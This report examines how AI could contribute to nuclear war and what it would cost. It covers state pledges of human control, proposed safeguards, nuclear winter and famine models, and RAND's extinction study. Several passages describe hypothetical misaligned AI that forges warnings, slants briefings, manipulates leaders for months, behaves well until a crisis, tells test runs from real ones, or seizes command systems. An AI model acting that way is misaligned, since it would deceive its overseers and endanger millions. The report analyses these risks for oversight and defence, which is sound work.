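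Officials could test an AI adviser by giving a copy of it the same evidence many times, presented as an exercise. A single different answer would mean little, because models often contradict themselves. But if 50 runs gave an average estimate of 20 percent and the real report gave 60 percent, that would be a serious warning. The test would take minutes and cost almost nothing. It would fail if the system could tell the exercise from the real thing, or if it slanted its answers in both.

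Inspecting a model's internal workings is not yet dependable. Fujimoto and Benz write that methods for translating those workings into concepts people understand are not mature enough to provide conclusive evidence.

The best check is probably to have analysts write down their own estimates before they see the AI's. The volunteers and cadets in the aircraft experiments did this, and they kept their first answer in most rounds. Nobody has compared the results with a version in which people saw the advice first, so we do not know how much writing down an answer first helped. The check also costs money, because the agency has to keep paying people to do work that the AI seems to do better, and that budget would be easy to cut after five years without an error. An organization's own rules can also defeat the check. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standard procedures require staff to trust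 an algorithm more than it deserves, errors will follow even if no individual is biased.

One slanted report would probably not be enough to start a war. Raising the probability of an attack from 20 to 60 percent multiplies the odds by six, compared with a thousand for each independent sensor in the earlier example. The slant would therefore matter little once missiles were reported in the air, because sensors could confirm or refute the report. It would matter more in the days before, when leaders decide whether to raise the alert level, move forces or strike first, and no sensor can show what the enemy intends. Research cited by Horowitz and Kahn also suggests that people become more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rise. A president might ask a trusted general instead, and the danger would then depend on where the general got his information.

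### How AI advice could prevent a war

Horowitz makes the most careful case that AI could make nuclear crises safer. He points out that tired, angry and badly trained people also make fatal mistakes. Armed forces want their systems to work and leaders want to keep control over escalation, so both have good reasons not to hand over decisions to a machine they cannot test. If AI recognized a missile launch sooner, leaders would have more time to think carefully.

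In Blair's timeline, the president has about seven minutes to decide. Using AI to halve the time before the president's briefing would extend this to about twelve minutes, but only if the president gets the time saved. Specialists at the Federation of American Scientists warned that faster systems can leave less time for judgment, communication and correction, and military planners might use the saved minutes to launch earlier.

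More information can help in other ways. Better analysis might have shown Soviet leaders in 1983 how many of the warning signs they were watching for had not appeared. An adviser could also remind a president that waiting is an option. These benefits depend on the AI reporting honestly, and the trusted adviser in the thought experiment would also have provided them for five years.

Horowitz expects trust in AI to go through three periods. At first people overrate the technology, and automation bias is at its worst. After some failures they trust it less than they should, and might ignore a system that could have exposed a false alarm. Eventually their trust matches what it can do. He suggests that a little excess distrust might be useful in missile warning, because it would guard against automation bias. But the third period assumes that people learn from experience how reliable a system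 is. They can do that if its errors are unintentional, but not if it behaves well until a crisis.

He also thinks the amount of risk states take with AI depends mainly on how sure they are that their nuclear forces would survive an attack. A state that trusts its submarines to survive can keep slow, human procedures. North Korea and perhaps Pakistan have more reason to fear losing their weapons in a first strike, so they would be more tempted by automation. They may also have less money to test it and fewer independent analysts to notice if its advice was wrong.

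## What "human control" of nuclear weapons covers

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised some form of human control over their nuclear weapons. Some of these promises cover the decision to use a weapon, others cover carrying out that decision, and a few cover the information behind it. An AI system that deceived a leader could cause a nuclear war without the government breaking its promise. No crisis has yet tested any of these promises, so most of the evidence is their wording and arguments about what it implies.

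### What governments have promised

The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects the statements.

| Who and when | What they promised | Step covered |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, June 2022 | "Human political control" of its weapons at all times, whatever AI they use | Decision |
| United States, Britain and France, August 2022 | Human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use | Information and execution |
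| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Decision |
| US Congress, defense act for fiscal 2025, Section 1638 | AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Execution |
| China, November 2025 | Humans take "the ultimate responsibility", and weapons stay under human control to prevent unauthorized actions | Responsibility and execution |
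| India, February 2026 | Decisions on nuclear weapons "will remain under human control" | Decision |
| Russia, 2026 | Human involvement and judgment play "a decisive role" | Not specified |
| United States, May 2026 | A human "in the loop", in all cases, for informing and executing the president's decisions | Information and execution |

Pakistan has also said it supports human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The list contains no promise from Israel or North Korea. North Korea's 2022 law provides for an automatic strike if an attack endangers its command system.

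The joint American, British and French wording of 2022 is the broadest, because it covers the information behind a decision. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, describe the Biden–Xi statement as an echo of that wording, but the statement omits the part about information. Scharre and Depp call the Biden–Xi statement a valuable first step. Section 1638 is narrower still. It sets out American policy on how a president's order is carried out, and assumes that the president had good reasons for giving it.

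Russia's promise is the vaguest. In a comment to the United Nations in December 2024, Russia opposed using terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements because international law does not clearly define them. That may be an excuse, but the complaint is fair. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) finds little clarity about what states mean by "human control" or "human in the loop". Under the Pentagon's 2012 definition, a human is in the loop if a weapon system needs an operator to select and authorize its targets. A human "on the loop" can stop the system, but the system does not need permission to act. These definitions were made for weapons that pick their own targets, and they do not cover whether a person or an AI wrote the president's briefing.

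### Votes and talks

The same governments have resisted outside scrutiny of AI in nuclear command. In November 2025 a committee of the UN General Assembly approved a resolution on the risks of this use by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to RSIS (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research institute.

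A state can vote against the resolution without contradicting a promise of human control, because the resolution covers the whole command system and several of the promises cover only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The resolution also opens by calling for the total elimination of nuclear weapons, which may have lost it some votes. General Assembly resolutions on such matters are not binding.

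Another forum was the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which commits most countries not to acquire nuclear weapons. The treaty's members hold the conference every five years, and the 2026 one ended in May without an agreed outcome. The American and Russian promises of 2026 appear in national reports that the two governments submitted to the conference, so each promise describes one country's own policy.

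In July 2026 Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders signed the Rome Declaration after a three-day assembly on AI and nuclear war. They asked for a treaty prohibiting the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear operations (Clarke, 2026, *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*). Such a treaty would go further than the governments' promises because it would limit what AI does before anyone makes a decision, though its effect would depend largely on who defined "reckless".

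The newest commitment is also the least formal. On 20 November 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on television that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent as applying it to "any military decisions" and then only to a "major military operation". He did not mention nuclear weapons, though a nuclear strike is surely a major operation. Two years earlier, Biden and Xi had affirmed human control over the decision, which is a stronger requirement than human involvement.

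According to Daily Pakistan's *Xi unites Trump, Putin on Nuclear Risk Talks at Shenzhen Summit*, Trump, Xi and President Putin had promised talks on reducing nuclear risks the day before Bessent spoke, but set no timetable. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, had expired in February. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that states might find it easier to cooperate on AI in nuclear forces than on other nuclear questions. The promises so far give this some support, but they are easy to make because they restrict nothing governments are known to be doing.

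### Three readings of "human in the loop"

"Human in the loop" can mean that a person carries out the launch (the execution reading), that a person decides on it (the decision reading), or that a person decides using information that no machine has shaped (the information reading). The table shows how far each reading would block the three routes by which a misaligned AI could cause a war.

| Reading | False warning | Manipulation of leaders | Command systems |
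|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | Open | Open | Blocks fully automatic launch |
| Decision | Open | Open | Also blocks giving an AI system launch authority |
| Information | Blocks false warnings from a government's own AI tools | Blocks manipulation through those tools | Adds little to the decision reading |

The execution reading, which requires only that people carry out the launch, protects against very little. If a government let an AI system decide when to fire and send a valid order, the requirement would still be met, because the crews would turn their keys as usual. Nobody tells them the reasons for an order.

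The decision reading rules this out, and it is the plainest reading of the British and Indian promises and the Biden–Xi statement. It does not cover a president who freely decides based on a forged warning or a slanted briefing. A promise also binds only the government that makes it, so codes, locks and isolation are needed to stop an AI system from breaking in and interfering with equipment.

In the Federation of American Scientists report, Austin Long shows how far AI could go under the decision reading, with the president still deciding at every step. He imagines putting the president's "black book" of strike options on a tablet, then linking the tablet to databases. Next, the tablet infers from the president's queries what the president wants to know but does not know how to ask for. Finally, it recommends courses of action with their pros and cons. Long thinks each step might be reasonable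 but probably adds risk.

Only the information reading addresses deception, but no government could fully follow it. Computers have interpreted radar signals since at least 1960, and Long notes that American intelligence already uses machine learning for much of the first processing of satellite images, because there are too many for people to handle. A more practical version would require at least one source of information to reach decision-makers without passing through an AI system, like the direct sensor feeds that officers learned to check in 1980. Forgeries from outside could still reach a leader through the news or an adviser's phone.

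The 2022 promise comes closest to the information reading because it covers "informing" the decision. But it requires only that a human be involved, which does not ensure that the information is correct. In 2026, an analyst involved in informing a decision turned a chatbot's mistake about a Chinese ship into a standard intelligence report.

### The argument that leaders will never hand over the decision

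AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) makes the best-developed case that fear of AI starting a nuclear war is misplaced. It argues that no government is likely to let AI decide on nuclear use, because AI is not trustworthy enough, laws and agreements forbid handing over the decision, politicians would refuse to do so, and armed forces do not need it.

The technical premise is that a government could trust AI with the decision only if enemies could not steer it by manipulating its inputs, which has proved very hard to ensure. There is also no data on fighting nuclear wars to train it on. These are good reasons not to delegate now, though they could weaken as the technology improves. The risk of manipulation also counts against the article's title, because armed forces already use AI in intelligence work, where a system that enemies can steer is dangerous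 too.

The legal premise, which rests on Section 1638 and the Biden–Xi statement, is the weakest of the four. The article concedes that governments could change or ignore such rules. The Arms Control Association reports that the major nuclear powers are not discussing how to enforce the principle of human control.

The argument is mainly political. Leaders trust their own judgment, and the article argues it is absurd to expect them to give up the most important decision of their lives. Only 3 percent of Americans say they can trust information from AI "almost all of the time", so a president who proposed handing over the decision could expect to lose office. Authoritarian rulers are even less willing to share power.

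This is convincing for a healthy leader in Washington or Beijing, but less so for a ruler who fears being killed in a first strike. The Soviet Union built Perimeter partly for that case, and Long suggests that a leader without a trusted successor might want an AI imitation of his own judgment to take over after his death. Such a ruler would not give up any control while alive.

The military premise is that AI adds little to nuclear targeting, because nuclear targets are mostly large and chosen in advance. In the war with Iran, by contrast, American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in four weeks and needed help finding them. A study of over 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals published by the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions. But published requests may leave out the most secret projects, and some nuclear targets, such as mobile missile launchers, do move. States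 might also automate for reasons other than efficiency, such as making a threat more believable.

Together, the premises make it unlikely that a major power will soon let AI order a launch. They do not rule out AI starting a nuclear war, because it could use false warnings or manipulation to deceive a leader who keeps full authority. AI Frontiers partly accepts this, listing deception among the real dangers and saying that deepfakes have already misled leaders of nuclear powers. It has in mind deception by armed forces and political campaigns, but a misaligned AI could use the same methods.

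Defenders of the argument can answer that leaders distrust advice they cannot check. AI Frontiers says that politicians would not blindly follow a machine against their own judgment, and earlier research suggests that people grow more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rise. This is a good answer to the worry that an AI adviser will suddenly recommend a strike, but it is less convincing when the leader does not know that AI was involved, or when AI has helped to form the judgment the leader now trusts. The survey of Americans asked about AI broadly, so it is weak evidence of how a general would treat a briefing that AI helped write and a colonel signed.

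### Safeguards beyond the promise

Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient. He and others have proposed further measures, most of which would weaken deterrence somewhat.

Longer decision times would do the most to reduce the danger from false warnings. Kimball wants the major powers to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) reports that India has promoted a UN resolution since 1998 urging states to take weapons off high alert. Critics object that waiting would make silos a more tempting target, and that putting forces back on alert during a crisis could look like preparation for an attack. The first risk seems tolerable for the United States, whose 400 silo-based missiles mostly carry one warhead each. Losing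 them all would remove less than a quarter of its deployed warheads. North Korea, which has no comparable submarine force, would risk much more by waiting.

Kimball also proposes automated "firebreaks" in command systems to block AI-enabled actions that lead toward nuclear escalation. The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* describes a joint project to draw up such measures and test them in tabletop exercises. The network has also called for fail-safe reviews, in which nuclear powers examine how their weapons would behave in a malfunction. The roundtable convened by the Federation of American Scientists said tests should also cover the people and the AI working together, including how they handle false alarms and deliberate manipulation. A firebreak that failed could block a legitimate order and so weaken the "always" half of the always/never requirement. Fail-safe reviews would produce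 a list of weaknesses useful to an enemy, so states would probably keep the results secret, and outsiders could not tell how thorough the reviews were.

Limits on AI in early warning would remove one possible source of false alarms and slanted summaries. A European Leadership Network report proposed halting the use of high-risk AI models in nuclear command until states agreed on how to assess the risks. Such limits would also forgo any accuracy AI would have added, and NTI (2025) lists greater confidence in warnings among AI's potential benefits. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* argues that critics should compare AI decision aids with the existing procedure for presidential decisions, which AI might improve. Limits on AI would also be harder to verify than limits on missiles, because inspectors cannot easily see what software a warning center runs. Lin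 therefore favors limits that each state imposes on itself. A state that adopted them would have to accept that its rivals might not.

Crisis hotlines would help officials learn whether an incident was an attack. In September 2026 US and Chinese experts warned that an AI system interfering with nuclear command could leave either government only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Later that month the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on when to notify each other. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution says news of an incident affecting nuclear command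 should quickly reach both leaders.

A hotline does little to weaken deterrence, but a government that used it to admit losing control of an AI system would expose a weakness. A state could also launch a cyberattack and use the hotline to blame a runaway AI. And the other side might not believe a true report, particularly during a crisis.

These measures do much less to protect against an AI system that manipulates people over months. In the Federation of American Scientists' report, Ankit Panda makes a proposal that might help. He wants the American program for screening nuclear personnel to take account of AI as it spreads into nuclear command, citing reported cases in which people's behavior changed after they interacted with AI systems. This would hardly weaken deterrence, but the program does not screen the president.

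## What a large nuclear war would do to people, climate and food

If a deceived government launched nuclear weapons, the war would harm people in the same ways as any other nuclear war. The deception would mainly affect its size. A war started by a false warning would most likely be between the United States and Russia, while manipulated leaders might start a smaller one, for example between India and Pakistan. Only two cities have ever suffered a nuclear attack, so estimates of either war's effects come mostly from computer models. Scientists can check parts of these models against data from Hiroshima and Nagasaki, large wildfires and volcanic eruptions.

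### Deaths from blast, fire and fallout

In 2019 Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security simulated a US–Russian war that begins with battlefield weapons and ends with each side firing 5 to 10 warheads at each of the other's 30 largest cities. It estimated 34 million deaths and 57 million injuries in the first few hours.

The most cited estimate, published in *Nature Food* in 2022 by Rutgers University climate scientist Lili Xia and her colleagues, is about ten times higher. According to CBS News' *Nuclear war between the U.S. and Russia*, they assumed a week-long war with 4,400 weapons and put the direct deaths at 360 million. Their scenario also includes attacks on China, Japan and western Europe. The United States and Russia have only roughly 3,570 warheads deployed, so both countries would have to bring weapons out of storage while under attack.

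For India and Pakistan, Xia's team estimated 27 million direct deaths from 100 weapons of 15 kilotons each, about the size of the Hiroshima bomb, and 164 million from 500 weapons of 100 kilotons. *Nuclear Famine* (Bivens, 2022), a report for an international doctors' group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, repeats these figures. The two countries have enough weapons for the smaller war but not the larger one, since they have about 360 warheads between them, most of them probably well below 100 kilotons. The smaller war would directly kill about 270,000 people per weapon, compared with about 80,000 in the US–Russian war, because South Asian cities are very crowded and because the US–Russian war would use 4,400 warheads, far more than there are large cities to hit.

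The toll from fallout, or radioactive dust, depends on how high the weapons explode. An explosion near the ground sucks up pulverized soil and buildings, and the most dangerous debris comes down within a day. Attackers would use these low explosions against buried missile silos. In 1979 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, estimated that a Soviet attack on American silos alone would kill between 2 and 20 million people, mostly through fallout. Higher explosions over cities spread blast and fire further but cause little local fallout. A war aimed at silos would therefore contaminate more land than one aimed at cities, which would produce more smoke.

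### From burning cities to a colder planet

Nuclear winter is the cooling that would follow if soot from burning cities spread through the upper atmosphere and blocked sunlight. Scientists first predicted it in the early 1980s, with twilight at noon and freezing temperatures in summer. Larger studies then moderated the most extreme predictions but confirmed that a superpower war would cause catastrophic cooling, as Ross (2025) recounts in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*

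The amount of soot that matters is the product of four quantities:

area burned × fuel per square meter × share of the fuel that becomes soot × share of the soot that reaches the stratosphere

The stratosphere is a dry, stable layer of air that begins about 7 kilometers up at the poles and 16 to 20 kilometers up at the equator. Errors in the four quantities multiply, so if each could be half or double the best guess, an estimate of 5 million tons could correspond to a true amount of anywhere from 0.3 million to 80 million tons, though all four are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction.

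The area burned depends mainly on how many weapons hit cities, because a warhead that hits a missile silo on the prairie burns very little. Many older studies assumed that states would use tens of thousands of powerful warheads, or their entire arsenals. A National Academies committee judged in *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that Congress requested, that states would more likely use about half their arsenals.

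Fuel is harder to estimate because nobody has good maps of what would burn in a modern city. Hiroshima burned in a firestorm, in which separate fires merge, the rising hot air draws in wind from all sides, and almost everything burns. The Nagasaki bomb was more powerful, but the fire there covered only about a quarter as much area. This was probably because there was less to burn, open ground stopped the flames, and hills shielded part of the city from the flash.

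How long soot stays in the air depends on how high it rises. Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere in about a week, but the stratosphere has almost no rain, and particles can stay there for one to several years. Smoke from the Hamburg firestorm of July 1943 reached an estimated 9 to 12 kilometers, roughly where the stratosphere begins at that latitude. Soot can also climb by itself, because it absorbs sunlight and heats the air around it. Scientists observed this after the Australian wildfires of 2019–2020, when smoke rose from 14 kilometers to 30 between January and March.

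The National Academies committee estimated that about 28 percent of the smoke from those wildfires reached the stratosphere, give or take 27 percentage points. The best-known nuclear war studies assume that about 80 percent of the soot reaches the stratosphere and rain removes the rest. A city firestorm might send up a larger share than the wildfires did, since many of the Australian fires were not intense enough to create the tall storm clouds that carry smoke upward.

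Black carbon, the part of smoke that absorbs the most sunlight, made up only about 2.5 percent of the Australian smoke, according to the model that best reproduced its rise. Some nuclear war simulations have assumed 100 percent, which sends the soot higher and keeps it there longer. In the same wildfire model, about 0.9 million tons of smoke reached the stratosphere, including roughly 0.02 million tons of black carbon. That is about 1/200 of the 5 million tons of soot in the smallest war that climate scientists usually simulate, so the wildfires are evidence for the mechanism only at a much smaller scale.

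Cooling is the best-supported link. Volcanic eruptions have cooled the planet by putting fine particles in the stratosphere, and the eruption of Tambora in 1815 led to crop failures in North America and Europe the next year. According to Ross, studies largely agree that the world would cool substantially if large amounts of soot reached the stratosphere. The models predict that 5 million tons of soot would lower the average global temperature by up to 1.8°C and reduce rain and snow by up to 8 percent.

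Soot would also heat the stratosphere and speed up the chemical reactions that destroy ozone, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Bivens cites a 2021 model in which a regional war removes a quarter of the world's ozone, and recovery takes at least twelve years. The most recent modeling study, *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026), examines the harm to people's health in simulations of the 15 years after such wars.

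### The Los Alamos objection

Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, argued in 2018 that most of the soot would never reach the stratosphere. They modeled the fire and the air above it together, using the standard scenario of a war between India and Pakistan with 100 Hiroshima-sized weapons. In their simulation, only about 0.2 million tons of soot got that high, instead of 5 million, and the effect on the climate was small.

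Alan Robock, a climate scientist at Rutgers, and his colleagues replied that the simulated target was a suburb of Atlanta, with a golf course and houses on large lots. Other scientists calculated that the Los Alamos team had underestimated the fuel in dense Asian cities by a factor of at least ten. The simulated fire lasted 40 minutes, while major city fires in the Second World War burned for hours or days. The Los Alamos team had also cited large forest fires as evidence that smoke would stay low, but the critics pointed out that smoke from Canadian fires in 2017 rose from 12 to 23 kilometers over two months.

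Reisner's team ran the model again with much more fuel. One run produced a clear firestorm, with winds of nearly 180 meters per second, but the team still found that little soot reached the stratosphere. This answers the complaint about the golf course, but the critics doubt that the model simulates large fires realistically, and no one can test it on a burning city.

Ross attributes the dispute largely to institutions. He writes that university scientists tend to find severe cooling, while scientists at the weapons laboratories, which would benefit from a more aggressive nuclear posture, tend to doubt it. His account favors the university side, and the division is not quite that neat. In 2020 Benjamin Wagman and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, found that plumes 2 to 4 kilometers high had negligible effects on the climate, but that more intense fires had increasingly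 large effects. Their conclusion seems the most reasonable for now. The critics are probably right that a suburb is a poor stand-in for Karachi or Mumbai, but 80 percent is probably too high a share, as the skeptics argue.

### What the official reviews have settled

The National Academies committee reviewed each step from explosion to hunger and described four scenarios for future researchers to model, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. It did no modeling of its own and did not try to settle the dispute, and fallout was outside its assignment. It concluded that uncertainty accumulates at every step but is greatest for the fires and their smoke and for how people and economies would respond. It recommended that research groups run their models on the same inputs and compare the results, as climate scientists have done for decades.

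The United Nations is preparing its first broad study since 1988 of the effects of nuclear war. The General Assembly set up a scientific panel in December 2024 to report in 2027, according to *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, a page from the UN's disarmament office, UNODA. UNODA scheduled a session in Geneva for September 2026. The panel's 21 members include Manvendra Dubey, a climate scientist at Los Alamos, according to New India Abroad's *Indian-origin scientist joins UN panel to assess nuclear war impact*. Both sides of the soot dispute may therefore have to agree on a text. The deputy chair, Tomonaga, a survivor of the atomic bombings, hopes to show that a nuclear war "would annihilate the human race", according to The Nation Thailand's *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair*. That goes further than Xia's worst case, in which more than a billion people survive.

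### How many would starve

Xia's team ran models of climate, crops and fisheries for six wars.

| War | Weapons | Soot in the stratosphere (million tons) | Direct deaths | Deaths from hunger within two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan | 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 260 million |
| India–Pakistan | 250 of 15 kilotons | 16 | 52 million | 930 million |
| India–Pakistan | 250 of 50 kilotons | 27 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
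| India–Pakistan | 250 of 100 kilotons | 37 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| India–Pakistan | 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States–Russia | 4,400 | 150 | 360 million | Over 5 billion |

Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine* reports that, in simulations, global calorie production fell by 7 percent in the first five years after the smallest war and by up to 50 percent after the largest war between India and Pakistan. After a US–Russian war, it was down by 90 percent in the third and fourth years. The team assumed that international trade would stop and that people would waste less food and eat some of the crops now used for biofuel. It also compared cases in which farmers kept their livestock with cases in which people ate some or all of the animals' feed.

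The team estimated deaths by calculating how many people the remaining food could supply with just under 2,000 calories a day and assuming everyone else would die. A rough check gives a similar result for the worst case. The world's food supply is about 2,900 calories per person per day. If 90 percent of it disappeared, the remaining 290 calories per person would be enough to feed about 15 percent of people at that level. About 5.7 billion of the 6.7 billion people in the team's population data would die.

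For the smallest war, the same calculation gives no deaths, because a 7 percent loss would leave about 2,700 calories per person per day if people shared the food equally. The estimate of 260 million deaths therefore depends heavily on the assumption that trade stops, which would leave importing countries hungry while exporters had enough. That assumption is probably too pessimistic for a small war. During the food price spike of 2007–2008, India and several other countries restricted rice exports, but most of the world's grain trade continued. The assumption matters much less for the US–Russian war, because there would be hardly any surplus to trade.

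Other assumptions make the estimates too low. An earlier study of the 5-million-ton case found losses of 3 to 16 percent for the main crops, but the National Academies committee points out that it left out shortages of labor, fuel, fertilizer and seed.

The size of the famine depends heavily on how much soot reaches the stratosphere, but a US–Russian war on this scale could cause a very large one even if the skeptics are mostly right. In the Los Alamos simulation, about one twenty-fifth of the 5 million tons usually assumed reached the stratosphere. At the same ratio, the US–Russian war would put 6 million tons there instead of 150 million, slightly more than the smallest war in the table. If a tenth reached it, the result would be close to the second row, with over 900 million deaths from hunger. Nobody has shown that the ratio would be the same for larger weapons, and the death tolls in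 both rows assume that trade stops.

### Stores, substitutes and safer places

World cereal stocks usually equal about 30 percent of a year's consumption, and a large part of them is in China. They could cover a 7 percent loss for about four years, but a 90 percent loss for only about four months. Animal feed is a larger reserve, because more than a third of the calories in the world's crops go to livestock, and only a small part of those calories comes back as meat, milk and eggs. Xia's team already assumed that people would eat some of this feed, so using it would not reduce the death toll much further.

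Fish could not make up for the lost crops. The National Academies committee cites a model in which the ocean catch falls by 30 percent after a war produces 150 million tons of soot. If hungry countries then fished harder in seas that were already overfished, the catch would eventually fall by 70 percent. Fish stocks that governments had managed well before the war would provide more of a buffer.

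The biggest hope is resilient foods, which people could produce with little sunlight or warmth. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, a review of this research, lists examples including seaweed, greenhouse crops, protein from microbes grown in tanks, and cold-tolerant crops moved to places that are now too warm for them. Researchers working with ALLFED, a nonprofit that studies how to feed people after disasters, calculated in 2024 that such foods could greatly reduce famine even after a war that produced 150 million tons of soot, provided countries kept trading. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* describes balanced diets for a winter that severe, with the caveat that they depend on how much industry, energy and trade survive. Resilient foods have not had realistic field trials, and a government that started building tanks and greenhouses after the war would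 have only months before its food stores ran out. Without preparation, it seems unwise to expect these foods to save more than a small part of those at risk.

The worst losses would be north of about 30 degrees latitude, in the United States, Europe, Russia and China, where growing seasons are already short. Countries nearer the equator would cool less. France would do fairly well after a small war, because it could keep the food it now exports, while Britain would lose a larger share of its food than India.

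In the worst case, CBS News reports, every country would starve except Australia, Argentina, Uruguay, Oman, Brazil, Paraguay and a few others. About 300 million people, less than 4 percent of humanity, live in the six named countries. New Zealand exports far more food than it needs, but the milk powder and frozen meat waiting for export would not last long if all trade ended. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* examines which hardy crops could then feed New Zealanders.

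These countries would still need fuel and spare parts. Australia could grow enough wheat, but it imports most of its refined fuel, and harvesters and trucks run on diesel.

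## Extinction, collapse and a weakened humanity

Even the worst war that Xia's team simulated would leave more than a billion people alive. Its effect on humanity's future would depend on what the survivors could rebuild and whether anything tried to stop them. Civilization has never collapsed worldwide, so the evidence about recovery comes from calculations, smaller historical cases and argument.

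### Four different outcomes

Human extinction is the death of every human being. Civilizational collapse is the loss of large-scale states, industry and trade while many people survive. The collapse is unrecovered if the survivors' descendants never rebuild. Disempowerment is humanity's lasting loss of control over its future, whether or not most people survive.

| Outcome | People | States and industry | Who shapes the future |
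|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | None | None | Nobody |
| Collapse | Many survive | Lost for decades or centuries | The survivors |
| Unrecovered collapse | Some survive | Never return | The survivors, within narrow limits |
| Disempowerment | Perhaps nearly all survive | May keep running | Something other than people, such as an AI system |

Philosophers call a risk existential if it threatens extinction or the permanent, drastic destruction of humanity's potential. ÓhÉigeartaigh's *Extinction of the human species* takes this definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Under it, a collapse counts only if humanity never recovers.

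Roman Britain is an example of a regional collapse without extinction. In the fifth century its towns emptied, coins went out of use and potters stopped using the wheel, but people kept farming and towns eventually returned. A US–Russian nuclear war could kill most of humanity without causing a worldwide collapse, because governments in Australia or Argentina might keep working.

People could also lose control without a war. In Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, an AI researcher who worked on the idea of "gradual disempowerment" writes that AI could disempower humanity either quickly, through a rogue system, or gradually. In the gradual case, people might hand over one job and one decision after another until their own choices no longer mattered much. This could happen without any deaths, although the researcher fears that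 extinction would follow.

### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

In May 2025 Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* at RAND. Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and they examined nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate heating of the climate. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they counted only the death of the whole species as extinction, and that they asked whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

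The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes three nuclear scenarios from RAND's study. In the first, a government deliberately brings AI models into the chain of decisions on nuclear use. In the second, an AI system deceives the people who decide. The deception may be "soft", such as messages that make an adversary look so dangerous that a strike seems necessary, or "hard", such as manipulated technical data. In the third, an AI system takes control without authorization, most likely through software and at a future time when safeguards are weak. RAND found no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints and cause extinction in any of these scenarios.

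That conclusion is partly about safeguards and partly about the effects of the war. On safeguards, the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026) quotes RAND's view that AI cannot cause nuclear use "at present" because command systems have strict protections. RAND adds that this could change if AI enters the decision chain or gains unauthorized access. RAND's claim is plausible if an AI would have to operate launch equipment itself, but it seems too strong if an AI could deceive people into launching, because codes and locks do not prevent that.

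The RAND study seems to rely more on the effects of the war. According to *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply by the Existential Risk Observatory, the full report treats both deception and unauthorized control as serious risks, and rates them as less than existential only because a single nuclear winter is unlikely to kill everyone.

For an AI system to kill everyone by any of the methods RAND examined, it would need four things:

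1. the objective of causing human extinction;
2. control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as launch equipment or chemical plants;
3. the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to hide what it is doing for long enough;
4. the ability to keep running without human maintainers, because it would have to hunt down survivors after society had started to collapse.

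Vermeer concludes that an AI system lacking any one of these four would fail. He thinks somebody could plausibly build one with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

The requirement that extinction be the objective is the most debatable. Vermeer says that none of the scenarios he studied could happen by accident. This seems right for nuclear weapons, since no one fighting a war for another purpose would have reason to target every remote island. But ÓhÉigeartaigh describes a highly capable AI system that alters the Earth's environment on a large scale for its own purposes and is indifferent to whether people survive. Humanity could then die out as a side effect.

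The study also cannot prove its hypothesis, because checking three kinds of catastrophe does not rule out a fourth. The Sociable quotes the study's finding that industrial gases with an extreme warming effect could make the planet uninhabitable. The team called this a "potential falsification" of the hypothesis, but could not say how AI would be instrumental in causing that outcome. The nuclear result is narrower and better supported.

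### Why the warheads would probably leave survivors

Vermeer gives three reasons why firing all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads would probably leave survivors. People are too numerous and too spread out for the explosions to hit everyone. Burning the most fuel-rich places would produce less soot than the asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs. There are also too few warheads to cover all usable farmland with fallout.

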